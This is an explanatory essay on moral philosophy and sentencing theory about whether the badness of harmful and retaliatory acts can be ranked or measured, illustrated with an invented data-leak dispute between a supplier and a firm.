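# Whether the badness of harmful acts can be measured well enough to rank retaliatory options

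## What it takes to call one retaliation less bad than another

Retaliation is a harmful act done to someone because of a wrong they did, whether to punish them, deter or stop further wrongs, or recover what was lost. Most of the limits that moral philosophers and lawyers put on it rest on comparisons. For example, a defender should not kill an attacker when breaking his arm would stop the attack, and a court should not jail someone for forty years for littering. Anyone who applies rules like these has to judge which of two harmful acts is worse, and sometimes by how much. Philosophers disagree about whether people can make such judgments well enough to act on them, and the same disagreement applies to an AI system that chooses a response on someone's behalf.

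Much of the vocabulary comes from the ethics of self-defense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) distinguishes two limits, necessity and proportionality. Necessity requires a defender to rank the available means of averting a threat and use the one that ranks best. Proportionality forbids bad effects that are excessive for the good achieved. For example, a woman may not use a flamethrower on someone who is about to slap her, even if she has no other defense. Applied to retaliation, necessity becomes a least-bad rule, under which an agent chooses the least bad response that serves a legitimate aim. The rule fits retaliation imperfectly because much retaliation comes after the damage is done, so it needs an aim other than averting a threat, such as deterring a repeat or recovering a loss.

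### The supplier and the firm

An invented dispute between two companies shows the information a least-bad rule would have to use. A supplier knowingly leaks a firm's files, which costs the firm $40,000 and irreversibly exposes 20 customers. The firm could respond in five ways.

| Act | Cost | Customers exposed | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The supplier's original leak* | $40,000 to the firm | 20 | No |
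| Do nothing | None to the supplier | 0 | Nothing to reverse |
| Complain to an arbitrator | $0 to $8,000 to the supplier | 0 | Yes |
| Withhold money the firm owes | $10,000 to the supplier | 0 | Yes |
| Publish a truthful warning | $5,000 to $30,000 to the supplier | 0 | Hard to reverse |
| Leak the supplier's files | $20,000 to $60,000 to the supplier | 50 | No |

### Harm, wrongness and blame

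In ordinary speech, "bad" covers how much an act hurts someone, how wrong it is, and how much blame the agent deserves. An act can rate high on one of these and low on another.

Harm is a setback to someone's interests, whether or not anyone acted wrongly. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, considers a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars. She is wronged if a thief took the money but not if it went missing by accident. Rabenberg judges that she is harmed in both cases, though not severely. He also accepts the philosopher Ben Bradley's requirement that a theory of harm should not presuppose that harming is morally wrong. This requirement matters for retaliation because, if harm had to be wrongful by definition, a justified response would do no harm and there would be no harm to minimize when choosing among justified responses.

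A response can be harmful without being wrong, and the reason it is not wrong affects what else the agent may do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of justification. In the first, a man is culpably trying to kill someone and only lethal force would stop him. He has no right against that force, so killing him harms him gravely but does not wrong him. In the second, an engineer saves five people by diverting a runaway trolley toward a workman on a side-track. The engineer may act permissibly, but the workman keeps his right to life, so the good has to exceed the harm by a wide margin, and many people think that someone owes compensation for his death. In the supplier case, the supplier's own conduct justifies whatever the firm may do to it. The 50 customers did nothing, so exposing them would need a justification of the second kind.

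Two acts can also be equally harmful but not equally wrong. Suppose one hiker negligently sends rocks down on a woman below him. Another hiker negligently concludes that a woman has pushed a boulder at an innocent person, and shoves her into the boulder's path to stop it. The two women face the same injury. Anyone who thinks using a person as a shield is worse than hurting her as a side effect will consider the second act the more serious wrong.

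Blame is also a separate matter. Bazargan's *Defensive Liability Without Culpability* (2016) describes people who bear some responsibility for a wrongful threat but are not culpable for it, because they acted under duress, on a justified mistake, or with a cognitive impairment. Motive also bears on blame. Thomas Hurka's *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right* notes that on many views a person who kills from sadistic hatred is more blameworthy than one who kills from excessive anger at injustice, but sets that difference aside when asking how seriously wrong the killing is. By the same reasoning, a firm that complains to the arbitrator out of spite does the supplier no more harm than one that complains calmly.

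Philosophers disagree about whether blame changes how much harm a wrongdoer must put up with. If an employee of the supplier had released the files through an honest mistake, the firm would still have lost $40,000. Jeff McMahan and others hold that an excuse lowers the amount of defensive harm to which a person is liable. Jonathan Quong disagrees. He finds it counterintuitive that a mugger who acts under mild coercion should be liable to less harm than one who acts freely, and he ties liability to the importance of the right under threat. The dispute doesn't affect this example, because the supplier acted knowingly, but an agent acting on real cases will often face it.

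Even measuring harm alone requires a baseline. Rabenberg discusses a counterfactual view, on which an act harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and a historical view, on which it harms them if it makes them worse off than they were before. If the firm withholds the $10,000, the supplier has $10,000 less than if it had been paid, so on the counterfactual view it suffers a harm of that size. But the supplier has no less cash than it had last week, so to call this a harm, a defender of the historical view has to argue that losing the use of a debt already counts as a loss. The costs in the table make most sense on the counterfactual view.

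### What a number on a scale can mean

Comparisons of badness vary in strength, and a classification from psychology distinguishes them. In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science argued for seven years over whether anyone could measure sensation, and never agreed. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, thought they were disputing the meaning of the word "measurement". He proposed asking what rule people use to assign the numbers, and how much the numbers could be changed without losing information.

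An ordinal scale gives only the order of items. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but the steps between its numbers have no fixed size. A geologist could relabel the three softest minerals 1, 50 and 51 without losing any information, as long as the numbers still rose with hardness across the whole scale.

An interval scale, such as Celsius, also represents the distances between items. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that an object at 60°C is not twice as hot as one at 30°C, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, which are not in a ratio of two to one. But the gap between 30°C and 60°C is twice the gap between 15°C and 30°C on both scales.

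A ratio scale also has a true zero, so one amount can meaningfully be called a multiple of another. Six kilograms is twice three kilograms, and the ratio is the same in pounds. Interval and ratio scales are both cardinal, meaning that their numbers convey more than order. An ordinal scale allows each number x to be replaced by any increasing function of x, an interval scale only by ax + b, and a ratio scale only by ax, where a is positive. Statisticians, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, have objected to using this classification to guide data analysis, but the question here is only what information a comparison needs.

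Stevens also pointed out that calendar dates form an interval scale, so it is meaningless to call one date twice another. Periods of time, which are differences between dates, form a ratio scale, so ten years is twice five years. On the counterfactual and historical views, harm is also a difference, between how well someone fares and a baseline. It could therefore make sense to call one act half as harmful as another even if it makes no sense to call one person half as well off as another.

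That conclusion depends on an interval scale for well-being that covers both parties, since the original harm and the retaliation fall on different people. Neither the interval scale nor the comparison between people is a safe assumption. As Hedden and Nebel (2024) recount in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, the economist Kenneth Arrow allowed only a ranking from better to worse for each person, with no comparisons between people. Later theorists suggested an interval scale, and John Broome and Matthew Adler have proposed a ratio scale.

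### Four tasks, and the scale each one needs

People who ask whether badness can be measured often have different jobs in mind, and some of the jobs need very little.

An order is enough to choose the least bad of several responses whose outcomes are certain. The order need not be complete, because the agent only has to find one response that is at least as good as each of the others. The clause about a legitimate aim is needed because without it the firm would always have to do nothing, since that harms the supplier least.

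Ranking the options can still be difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a victim who can save his life either by pushing his attacker off a ledge, which breaks the attacker's leg, or by jumping himself, which breaks his own arm. The broken leg is the greater harm, yet most people would let the victim push. One influential explanation is that harm to a liable person counts for less, so the defender should minimize discounted harm. But discounting a harm means reducing it by some amount, and a ranking doesn't show how large each harm is. So although the rule needs only a ranking of the options, the agent may have to judge how much worse one harm is than another to produce it.

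Judging whether a retaliation is less bad than the original wrong requires a single ranking that includes both. Ranking wrongs and responses separately is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to the Notion of Retributive Proportionality* imagines two legal systems, one with fines from $1 to $100 and the other with prison terms from 40 to 60 years. Both could rank crimes correctly and always give the worse crime the heavier penalty. But because neither compares how bad a crime is with how severe its penalty is, the first would punish murder with a $100 fine and the second would imprison people for decades for littering.

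Requiring retaliation to be less bad than the original wrong is stricter than the usual limit on self-defense. Many philosophers think self-defense can be proportionate even when the victim does the attacker more harm than the attacker threatened. A retaliator who accepts the stricter limit therefore needs a further reason for it.

**Making the response half as bad** requires ratios of badness, which are harder to get than dollar figures suggest. A $20,000 loss need not be half as bad as a $40,000 loss, and the same sum may ruin a small company but barely affect a large one. The arithmetic also doesn't work for every entry in the table, since 20 customers can be halved to ten but "irreversible" can't be halved.

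Choosing between options with uncertain outcomes requires knowing how much worse one outcome is than another. Hurka uses an example by Frank Jackson, in which a doctor has three treatments for a patient. One of the first two will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. The third is safe and will cure him almost entirely. The doctor should plainly choose the third, but the order of the outcomes (full cure, near-cure, death) is not enough to show this. If their badness scores are 0, 1 and 100, either of the first two treatments has an expected badness of 50, compared with 1 for the safe treatment. If the scores are 0, 9 and 10, the order is the same, but the expected badness is 5 for either gamble and 9 for the safe treatment, which favors gambling.

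An interval scale avoids this problem. If the doctor replaces every score x with ax + b, where a is positive, each expected score E becomes aE + b, and the ranking of the treatments stays the same. That is why Hurka thinks a moral view that deals with probabilities needs a cardinal measure. He also reports Seth Lazar's objection that minimizing expected wrongness gives the wrong results in cases involving permissions, such as self-defense. A cardinal measure may therefore be necessary for choosing under risk but not sufficient.

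The chance that a response will work also matters. Suppose killing an attacker has a 0.9 chance of saving the victim and breaking his arm has a 0.1 chance. Most people would accept the killing as necessary. If breaking his arm had a 0.7 chance, many would hesitate. Knowing only that death is worse than a broken arm is not enough to determine the probability at which the verdict should change.

### Which of the firm's comparisons look easy

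Some of the firm's comparisons seem to need no measurement. The complaint costs the supplier at most $8,000, exposes nobody and is reversible, while leaking the supplier's files costs at least $20,000, exposes 50 people and is irreversible. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend the principle behind this judgment, which they call Strong Pareto. It holds that if one option dominates another, meaning it is better on at least one dimension and worse on none, it is better overall. The complaint also looks milder than withholding $10,000, since both are reversible and the complaint's highest cost is lower. And the complaint, the withheld payment and the warning all look less harmful than the original leak, which cost $40,000, more than any of them could.

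The warning and the withheld payment are harder to compare. The warning might cost the supplier half as much as the withheld payment or three times as much, and it is harder to take back. The more harmful option may also be the less wrongful one, since withholding the payment may break a promise to pay, whereas a truthful warning may wrong nobody even if it costs the supplier $30,000.

The retaliatory leak is hard to rank against the original one. If it causes $60,000 in damage, it is worse in both money lost and people exposed, and equally irreversible. If it causes $20,000, it does half the financial damage of the original but exposes 30 more people, so ranking the two requires deciding how much financial loss is as bad as exposing one customer. If harm to a wrongdoer counts for less, the supplier's loss should be given less weight, but the harm to the 50 customers still counts in full.

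Part of the difficulty is that the table's columns use different scales. Dollars and headcounts have true zeros, while reversibility, as the example gives it, has only an order, from "yes" through "hard" to "no". Hedden and Nebel describe two obvious ways to combine such columns and find fault with both. The first reduces dollars and headcounts to ranks, which discards the information that $60,000 is far more than $10,000. The second turns reversibility into numbers, for instance by counting how many alternatives do worse on it. This is arbitrary, because an option's score would then depend on how many other options the firm happened to list. A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya seems to make the problem worse. It shows that no method of producing a complete overall ranking from such mixed information can satisfy a set of plausible conditions together. Hedden and Nebel reply that the theorem relies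 on too restrictive a conception of measurement, but they offer no method of their own and doubt that any single method would suit every case.

There are four main views about comparing retaliatory options. Hurka and others think that people can measure the seriousness of wrongs in numbers, at least roughly. A more cautious view is that people can rank wrongs but cannot measure how far apart they are. Others, including Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang, argue that some options are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to each other. The fourth view is that an unclear comparison is itself a reason to choose the milder response.

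## The view that the seriousness of wrongs can be measured in numbers

Anyone who wants to put numbers on wrongs must first show that some wrongs are more serious than others. Several ancient Stoics denied this. *Wisdom from the Early Stoics, Zeno of Citium 74* (2025), a post on the blog The Death of Marcus Aurelius, reprints a passage in which the biographer Diogenes Laertius says that Zeno, Chrysippus and Persaeus considered all sins equal. They argued that one truth is no truer than another and one falsehood no falser, so one sin can't be more of a sin than another. Similarly, they said, a traveler a hundred furlongs from the town of Canopus and a traveler one furlong away are equally not in Canopus.

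If all wrongs were equally serious, a firm that had decided to wrong its supplier would do no greater wrong by leaking all the supplier's files than by breaking a small promise. The firm could still compare how much harm each response does, but wrongness would give it no reason to prefer the less harmful one.

The Stoic doctrine that all wrongs are equal had critics inside the school as well as outside it. Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum* (edited by R. D. Hicks, 1925), names two Stoics, Heraclides of Tarsus and Athenodorus, who held that sins are not equal. Cicero objected in *De Finibus* that offenses vary in importance with the things they concern. When the Stoics compared wrongs to a set of badly tuned lyres, he replied that the lyres can all be out of tune without being equally so. Plutarch, in *De Stoicorum repugnantiis*, attacked the matching doctrine that all right acts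 are equal. He argued that it makes putting up with a fly's bite as fine as being brave, yet Chrysippus himself thought it silly to praise anyone for putting up with the fly.

Thomas Hurka concedes more to the Stoics, accepting in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right* that an act is either permitted or not, so no act can be more wrong than another. He then defines a different property, seriousness, by analogy with height. A person is either over six feet tall or not, but someone who is six feet ten is over by much more than someone who is six feet one. Wrongness is like being over six feet tall, and the features that make an act wrong are like height, which comes in degrees. The same reasoning applies to the Stoics' own example, since neither traveler is in Canopus but one is a hundred times farther away.

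Alastair Norcross, in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, argues that utilitarians should drop the line between right and wrong and say only which acts are better than which, and by how much. He imagines that morality requires Smith and Jones each to give $10,000 to charity. Smith is wavering between $9,000 and $10,000, and Jones between $7,999 and $9,000. If crossing the line from wrong to right mattered much in itself, it would be more important to persuade Smith. No utilitarian would think so, because persuading Jones raises $1 more. *Degrees and Demands* (2025) likewise calls it arbitrary to label an act wrong for being slightly worse than the best one. A least-bad rule is compatible with this view, since the firm could compare its responses without deciding which of them are wrong.

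Norcross's argument is for people who judge acts by their consequences. He thinks deontologists, who hold that some kinds of act are wrong even when they would do more good, mostly care about properties that don't come in degrees, such as being a lie or the killing of an innocent person. Hurka can accept this too. Being a murder and breaking a promise don't come in degrees, but the first counts far more heavily against an act than the second. That difference in weight is enough for his definition.

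### Hurka's two measures

The weights come from W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which are considerations that count for or against an act and can outweigh one another. Hurka claims that the intuitions people use to rank these duties also provide rough ratios between their strengths. He says, for example, that the duty not to murder is more than ten times stronger than the duty not to break a promise. He relies on intuition for this, and only surveys could show how many people share it.

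His better argument is that anyone who weighs duties in Ross's way already needs more than a ranking. Sometimes two lesser duties together oppose a greater one, and knowing that the greater one outweighs each of them doesn't show whether it outweighs the two combined. Choices under uncertainty, such as Frank Jackson's example of the three treatments, also require more than a ranking. People make both kinds of judgment all the time, so they must have at least a rough sense of magnitude.

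Given such magnitudes, a wrong act that also fulfills a duty can be scored in two ways. On the absolute-strength view, only the strength of the violated duty counts. On the gap view, the score is the strength of the violated duty minus the strength of the fulfilled one. Hurka compares an act that violates a duty of strength 10 while fulfilling one of strength 6 with an act that violates a duty of strength 6 while fulfilling one of strength 1. The first act is more serious on the absolute-strength view, by 10 to 6, but the second is more serious on the gap view, by 5 to 4.

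This matters for retaliation because retaliation often deters further wrongs, which fulfills a duty to protect people. Suppose that leaking the supplier's files would violate a duty of strength 10 but fulfill a duty of strength 6 by protecting other firms. Withholding the payment would break a promise of strength 6 and deter hardly anyone, so its protective value is 1. The supplier's original leak violated a duty of strength 8 and did no good.

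| Act | Duty violated | Duty fulfilled | Absolute strength | Gap | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The supplier's original leak* | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leak the supplier's files | 10 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Withhold money the firm owes | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

The two views differ on which response is less serious and on whether the retaliatory leak is less serious than the wrong that provoked it, even though both use the same numbers. So someone could measure every duty perfectly and still not know whether the retaliation was worse.

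Hurka thinks the right view depends on the kind of duty. Suppose someone ought to save ten people from drowning but saves only six because he doesn't want to miss the start of a TV show. It would be odd to judge him as harshly as if he had saved nobody, so the gap view fits. But if someone wrongly steals money to repay a debt, Hurka doesn't think the repayment makes the theft much less serious. He also doubts that a doctor who kills one person and uses the organs to save five patients should feel significantly less guilt because the five survived. Retaliatory leaking looks more like the theft and the killing than like the rescue, since the firm harms some people to protect others. If so, deterrence does little to reduce its seriousness.

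But the absolute-strength view also has an awkward result. If killing an innocent person is permissible only when it saves at least twenty lives, then on the absolute-strength view killing one to save nineteen is as serious as killing one to save nobody. Hurka therefore suggests combining the two measures for deontological wrongs. Killing one to save five would be as serious as failing to save twenty people on the absolute-strength view and fifteen on the gap view. If the two are weighted equally, it would be as serious as failing to save seventeen and a half.

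With equal weights, the retaliatory leak scores 7, which makes it less serious than the original leak and more serious than withholding the payment. But this ranking depends on the weights. If absolute strength gets less than a fifth of the weight, the retaliatory leak becomes less serious than withholding the payment. If it gets more than two thirds, the retaliatory leak becomes more serious than the original one. Hurka doesn't fix the weights, and he admits he has no decisive argument against using the gap view for everything.

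A similar question comes up when someone is entitled to retaliate but goes too far. If an attack entitles a victim to inflict 30 units of harm and she inflicts 60, then on the gap view, only the extra 30 count against her. Hurka is skeptical of subtracting the permitted 30, at least when she acts in cold blood, because the permission doesn't then seem to make her wrong much smaller.

### Wrongness as the value an agent passes up

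Gustafsson (2016), in *Consequentialism with Wrongness Depending on the Difficulty of Doing Better*, offers a more detailed measure for people who judge acts by their consequences. It begins with the value an agent loses by not choosing the best option. If three acts would produce outcomes worth 100, 99 and 0, their wrongness is 0, 1 and 100.

Gustafsson then adds difficulty, meaning how hard it is for someone to bring herself to choose an act. A soldier who tried to fall on a landmine to save his comrades would succeed, but choosing to do it is very hard. Gustafsson scores ease from 0 for impossible to 1 for no difficulty. Suppose a person does something worth 10 when the only better act is worth 100. If the better act has an ease of 0.9, the wrongness is 90 × 0.9, or 81. If its ease is 0.1, the wrongness is 9.

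The ease of the act the agent actually performs makes no difference to how wrong it is. Björn Eriksson had earlier proposed a formula in which it did, but Folke Tersman found a counterexample in which an act worth 100 out of a possible 101 came out almost nine times as wrong as an act worth nothing, only because it was harder to do. Eriksson still thinks that going to extra trouble to do wrong makes the wrong worse, which would count against elaborate revenge. Gustafsson replies that this intuition has no basis in consequentialism.

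When several better acts are available, Gustafsson adds up the lost value piece by piece and weights each piece by the ease of the easiest act that would have secured it:

W(x) = ∫ e(z) dz, from z = V(x) to z = V(best)

Here V is the value of an act's consequences and e(z) is the ease of the easiest act worth at least z. Suppose leaking the supplier's files is worth 0 overall, counting any deterrence. Publishing a truthful warning is worth 80 and has an ease of 0.9. Complaining to the arbitrator is worth 100, but its ease is 0.4 because the owner is furious and finds it hard to wait for a ruling. The first 80 units of lost value are multiplied by 0.9, giving 72, and the last 20 by 0.4, giving 8, so the leak has a wrongness of 80. If the firm could not have published a warning, the wrongness would be 100 × 0.4, or 40. Having an easy, milder option therefore makes the harsh response more wrong.

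The measure can also compare the retaliation with the original wrong. If the supplier's leak also lost 100 units of value, and the supplier could have refrained without difficulty, the wrongness of that leak is 100. The firm's leak does the same damage but scores 80, because restraint was harder for the firm.

On this measure, a hot-tempered owner gets a lower score than a calm one for the same leak, but many people would say that temper affects how much to blame him, not how wrong the leak was. Gustafsson also does not say how to find numbers like 0.4. He stays neutral between theories of difficulty and claims only that his measure is one plausible option.

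### Nozick's formulas

Robert Nozick applied arithmetic directly to punishment and self-defense in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He considers a retributive theory on which the punishment a wrongdoer deserves is

R = r × H

where H is the seriousness of the harm and r is the wrongdoer's degree of responsibility for it, from 0 to 1. He leaves open whether H is the harm done, the harm intended or some combination. Because r is never more than 1, the deserved punishment is never greater than the harm. The wrongdoer also has to pay compensation, though, so the total cost to him can be greater.

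Self-defense has a higher limit. A defender may inflict harm up to f(H), which rises with the threatened harm, H, and is never less than H. If the attacker is responsible, she may also inflict in advance the punishment he deserves, r × H, which raises the limit to f(H) + r × H. Any amount A that she inflicts beyond f(H) is subtracted from the later punishment, leaving r × H − A. She must also use no more force than she needs. If she would need more than the limit allows, she has a duty to retreat.

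Suppose the firm catches a leak in progress that threatens $40,000 of harm (H), with dollars as the measure of harm. The supplier was careless, not malicious, so r is 0.5 and the deserved punishment is $20,000. If f(H) is 1.25 times H, or $50,000, the firm may impose up to $70,000 of harm to stop the leak, if it needs to. If stopping it costs the supplier $60,000, the firm has used $10,000 of the punishment in advance, and only $10,000 remains. If the supplier bears no responsibility at all, the limit falls to $50,000 and no punishment may follow. If stopping the leak would require $75,000 of harm, the firm may not stop it in either case.

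The formulas explain how an innocent attacker can be liable to defensive force but not to punishment, and why a defender may use more force against a guilty attacker. They don't specify f, and most of the disagreement is about what it should be. For example, some philosophers appeal to the supreme value of life to rule out killing in defense of property or against minor assaults. Steinhoff, in *Proportionality in Self-Defense*, argues that their accounts are untenable. Both sides could accept Nozick's formula but define f very differently.

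A limit based on r × H may also be too low to deter anyone. Nozick compares a wrongdoer's expected gain with his expected cost. Suppose the supplier would gain $40,000 from a leak and has a 20% chance of being caught. If caught, it would pay $40,000 in compensation, $10,000 in other costs and $40,000 in punishment. Its expected cost is 0.2 × $90,000, or $18,000. Its expected gain is 0.8 × $40,000, or $32,000, so it still expects to profit from the leak. The punishment would have to rise to $110,000, nearly three times the harm, to cancel that profit. When wrongdoers usually escape, a retaliator may have to choose between deterring them and limiting their punishment to what they deserve.

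Nozick also points out a problem for theories that say a punishment should match the crime. The crime was both harmful and wrong. If the punishment matches only the harm, it doesn't fully match the crime, but if it also matches the wrongness, it is itself unjustified. One solution is to compare a justified retaliation with the original act only by how much harm each does.

### Getting numbers from choices under risk

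All of these formulas need numbers as inputs. One way to get them is from the risks a conscientious person would take, much as economists infer how much people value outcomes from the gambles they accept.

Gustafsson describes a case from Donald Regan that has the same structure as Jackson's example. One act is certain to be a minor wrong, and each of two others is equally likely to be right or to be a major wrong. Whether a conscientious person gambles on one of the other two depends on how serious the minor wrong is compared with the major one. Gustafsson explains this by saying that she minimizes expected wrongness, which is calculated by multiplying the seriousness of each possible wrong by its probability and adding the results. If so, she should switch between gambling and the minor wrong when the minor wrong is exactly half as serious as the major one. Finding the point where she switches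 therefore reveals the ratio between the seriousness of the two wrongs.

The same method works for other probabilities. Suppose she judges that committing a certain theft is exactly as bad as imposing a 1% risk of killing someone. If the risk does no wrong when nobody dies, then

S(theft) = 0.01 × S(killing) + 0.99 × 0

where S is seriousness, so killing is 100 times as serious as theft. Since an act that does no wrong gets a score of zero, the result is a ratio scale.

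The method can also test the claim that seriousness has a cardinal scale, at least for one person at a time. Suppose she says that breaking someone's arm is as bad as a 5% risk of killing. That makes it five times as serious as theft, so she should also judge a theft that is certain to happen to be as bad as a 20% risk of breaking an arm. If she says 50% instead, her answers don't fit a single scale.

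With such a scale, the firm could compare responses whose effects are uncertain. Suppose withholding the payment is certain to be a wrong of 6, and publishing the warning is a wrong of 30 if the warning is false and no wrong otherwise. If the warning has a 10% chance of being false, publishing it has an expected wrongness of 3 and is the better choice. At a 20% chance, both options have an expected wrongness of 6.

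The result depends on how people think about risk. If it is somewhat wrong to endanger a person even when nothing happens to him, the equation should give a harmless risk a value above zero. If a 1% risk of killing that harms no one is half as serious as a theft, the same judgment makes killing only about 50 times as serious as theft, not 100. Nozick takes seriously the idea that imposing a risk can itself violate someone's rights, perhaps because it frightens the person at risk. A person who is unusually cautious about gambles would also give inflated scores to the worst outcomes, without necessarily thinking them worse than other people do.

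A case of self-defense illustrates Seth Lazar's objection to the rule of minimizing expected wrongness. Suppose a woman is 99% sure that a man is trying to kill her. Defending herself carries a 1% chance of wronging an innocent man, while letting herself be killed wrongs nobody. Under this rule, she should submit. The rule would also require the firm to do nothing, unless the firm compares only responses that serve its legitimate aim. The firm would then have to decide how likely a response must be to work before including it in the comparison.

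### Theories that refuse the trade

Some moral theories do not allow a theft to be weighed against a risk of killing. On one reading of Kant, an act violates a strict duty if nobody could coherently imagine everyone acting on its principle. Contradiction has no degrees, so no such violation is more serious than another. Hurka objects that falsely promising to have lunch would then be as serious as murder and would deserve the same punishment. The Stoics also held that all wrongs are equally serious, and most people are more confident that this is false than they are in any theory that implies it.

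Other theories build exceptions into their rules, such as "never kill an innocent person except to save at least twenty lives." Henry Sidgwick thought a coherent deontology had to take this form, and Alan Donagan defended it. Under such a theory, murder can be more serious than promise-breaking, but killing one person to save two can't be more serious than killing one to save five, because both acts break the same rule and no second duty is weighed against it. Under a rule against exposing innocent customers except to prevent a catastrophe, a leak that deters many future wrongs would be as serious as one that deters none.

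A third kind of theory forbids killing the innocent no matter how many lesser wrongs it would prevent. This seems to make killing infinitely more serious than theft. But any fraction of infinity is still infinite, so even a one-in-a-million risk of killing would outweigh any certain theft. A thief would then be forbidden to drive across town to return what he stole, because he might kill someone on the way.

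Defenders of such prohibitions can reply that the prohibitions cover killing, not every act that might kill, and that small risks fall under a different rule. They then have to say which risks are too large. Nozick considers setting the limit by expected harm, so that an act violates someone's rights if the probability of harm times its size reaches a fixed value. This would again require measuring the badness of harms in numbers. If a 1% risk of death and a 20% risk of a broken arm were both exactly at the limit, death would count as 20 times as bad as a broken arm.

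Nozick doubts that believers in natural rights can use such a limit, because they hold that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. If they set the limit at the harm of losing a penny, and counted a death as a $10 million harm, they would have to forbid any risk of death of one in a billion or more, which would rule out most of ordinary life. If they set it higher, they would have to explain why stealing the penny is still forbidden. He also notes that risks add up. A hundred separate acts that each carry a 1% risk of death together have a 63% chance of killing at least one person, even if each act is within the limit.

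He didn't conclude that expected harm must be the right measure, because a better theory might sort risky acts by something other than probability and harm. It might then forbid one act while permitting another with a higher expected harm. For example, people accept the risks of mining and railways but would not accept compulsory Russian roulette at the same odds, because the game has too little value. But he knew of no satisfactory theory of this kind. The refusal to trade is therefore most convincing when outcomes are certain. Retaliators rarely know exactly what their acts will do, so they have to treat some risks of grave harm as acceptable.

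Accepting some risks doesn't require an exact exchange rate. A person may be able to say only that a certain theft is as bad as a risk of killing somewhere between 0.5% and 5%. Killing is then 20 to 200 times as serious as the theft, the kind of rough ratio Hurka has in mind. Given this range, the theft is less serious than a 10% risk of killing, which is equivalent to at least two such thefts. But a 1% risk is equivalent to anywhere from a fifth of a theft to two thefts, so the person can't tell from this range which is worse.

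## The view that wrongs can be ranked but not measured

Someone can doubt even rough ratios of this kind and still be sure that murder is worse than robbery and robbery worse than shoplifting. Theorists of punishment have developed this view in the most detail, because courts have to choose sentences and nobody knows how to calculate one. The legal theorist Andrew von Hirsch observes in *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing* that armed robbers plainly deserve substantial punishment, but that we can't tell by intuition whether this means two or three years in prison.

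### Ordinal and cardinal proportionality

Von Hirsch separates two questions about proportionality. Ordinal proportionality concerns how punishments compare with one another. It requires equally severe punishments for equally serious crimes, unless special circumstances change the harm or the offender's culpability. It also requires more severe punishments for more serious crimes, with suitable spacing between them. Suppose burglary is a little worse than theft, and murder is far worse than either. A court that gave thieves one year, burglars 19 years and murderers 20 would rank the crimes correctly but space the sentences badly.

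Cardinal proportionality is the fit between one punishment and one crime, taken by themselves. Ryberg (2021), in *Retributivism and the (Lack of) Justification of Proportionality*, gives the example of ten years in prison for pickpocketing, which would be disproportionate even in a system that ranked all its penalties correctly.

Von Hirsch thinks desert gives much firmer guidance about the first question than about the second, because punishment expresses blame, which distinguishes a fine from a tax of the same amount. If a court punishes one crime more severely than another, it condemns that crime more strongly. If two people commit equally serious crimes and the court gives one of them a longer sentence because he seems more likely to reoffend, it treats him as more to blame, although he did nothing worse.

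Ryberg doubts that a ranking of crimes leads so directly to a ranking of punishments. If offenders deserve condemnation, a court could condemn them in words, and a worse crime would call for stronger words rather than a longer prison term. Von Hirsch answers that hard treatment gives people who are tempted to offend an extra, prudential reason not to. Similarly, a firm that only wants to condemn its supplier's leak can write a letter, so it needs some further aim, such as deterrence, to justify harming the supplier in retaliation.

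Despite its name, ordinal proportionality needs more than an ordinal scale. Its spacing requirement is about distances, and an ordinal scale, in Stevens's classification, contains no information about distances. If spacing means only that a bigger gap in seriousness calls for a bigger gap in severity, a judge has to be able to rank the gaps as well as the crimes. If it means that the gaps must be in proportion, the judge needs an interval scale for crimes and another for punishments.

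Davis (1999), in *The Science of Sentencing*, complained that von Hirsch's terms conflict with Stevens's. Von Hirsch replied that he was entitled to borrow a word and redefine it, as physicists do when they speak of the "spin" of an electron, which doesn't rotate like a top. Davis answered in *Scaling Punishments* that physicists had taken "spin" from everyday speech, whereas von Hirsch had redefined two technical terms that writers on punishment already used in the standard sense. Berman (2021), in *Proportionality, Constraint, and Culpability*, avoids the problem by using the terms "comparative" and "absolute" proportionality.

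Von Hirsch may well be entitled to his vocabulary, but his reply doesn't remove the need to compare how far apart wrongs are in seriousness. Anyone who believes that people can only rank wrongs has to give up the spacing requirement, and would then have no objection to the court that gave burglars 19 years and murderers 20.

### Ranking harms by their effect on a person's living standard

Ranking crimes requires a way to compare harms to different interests. Von Hirsch divides seriousness into harm and culpability. Criminal law has categories for culpability, such as intention and negligence, but it offers much less guidance on whether a burglary does more harm than a beating. Von Hirsch first proposed judging harm by how much a crime affects the victim's ability to direct her own life, but he explains in *Proportionality in the Philosophy of Punishment* (1991) that he later found this test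 somewhat artificial. He and the Swedish legal scholar Nils Jareborg replaced it with the crime's effect on the victim's living standard, understood broadly to include non-economic well-being.

Burton (2007), in *Criminalisation*, describes how the method works. The assessor begins by asking which of four interests the crime affects:

- physical integrity, which covers health, safety and freedom from pain
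- material support and amenity, which runs from food and shelter to luxuries
- freedom from humiliation
- privacy and autonomy

For each interest, the assessor then asks which level of living standard the crime intrudes on in a typical case with a typical victim. That level determines the band of harm.

| Level the crime intrudes on | What that level provides | Band of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subsistence | Survival with only basic capacities | I, grave |
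| 2. Minimal well-being | A minimum of comfort and dignity | II, serious |
| 3. Adequate well-being | An adequate degree of comfort and dignity | III, upper-intermediate |
| 4. Enhanced well-being | A quality of life well above adequate | IV, lower-intermediate |
| None, or only marginally | – | V, lesser |

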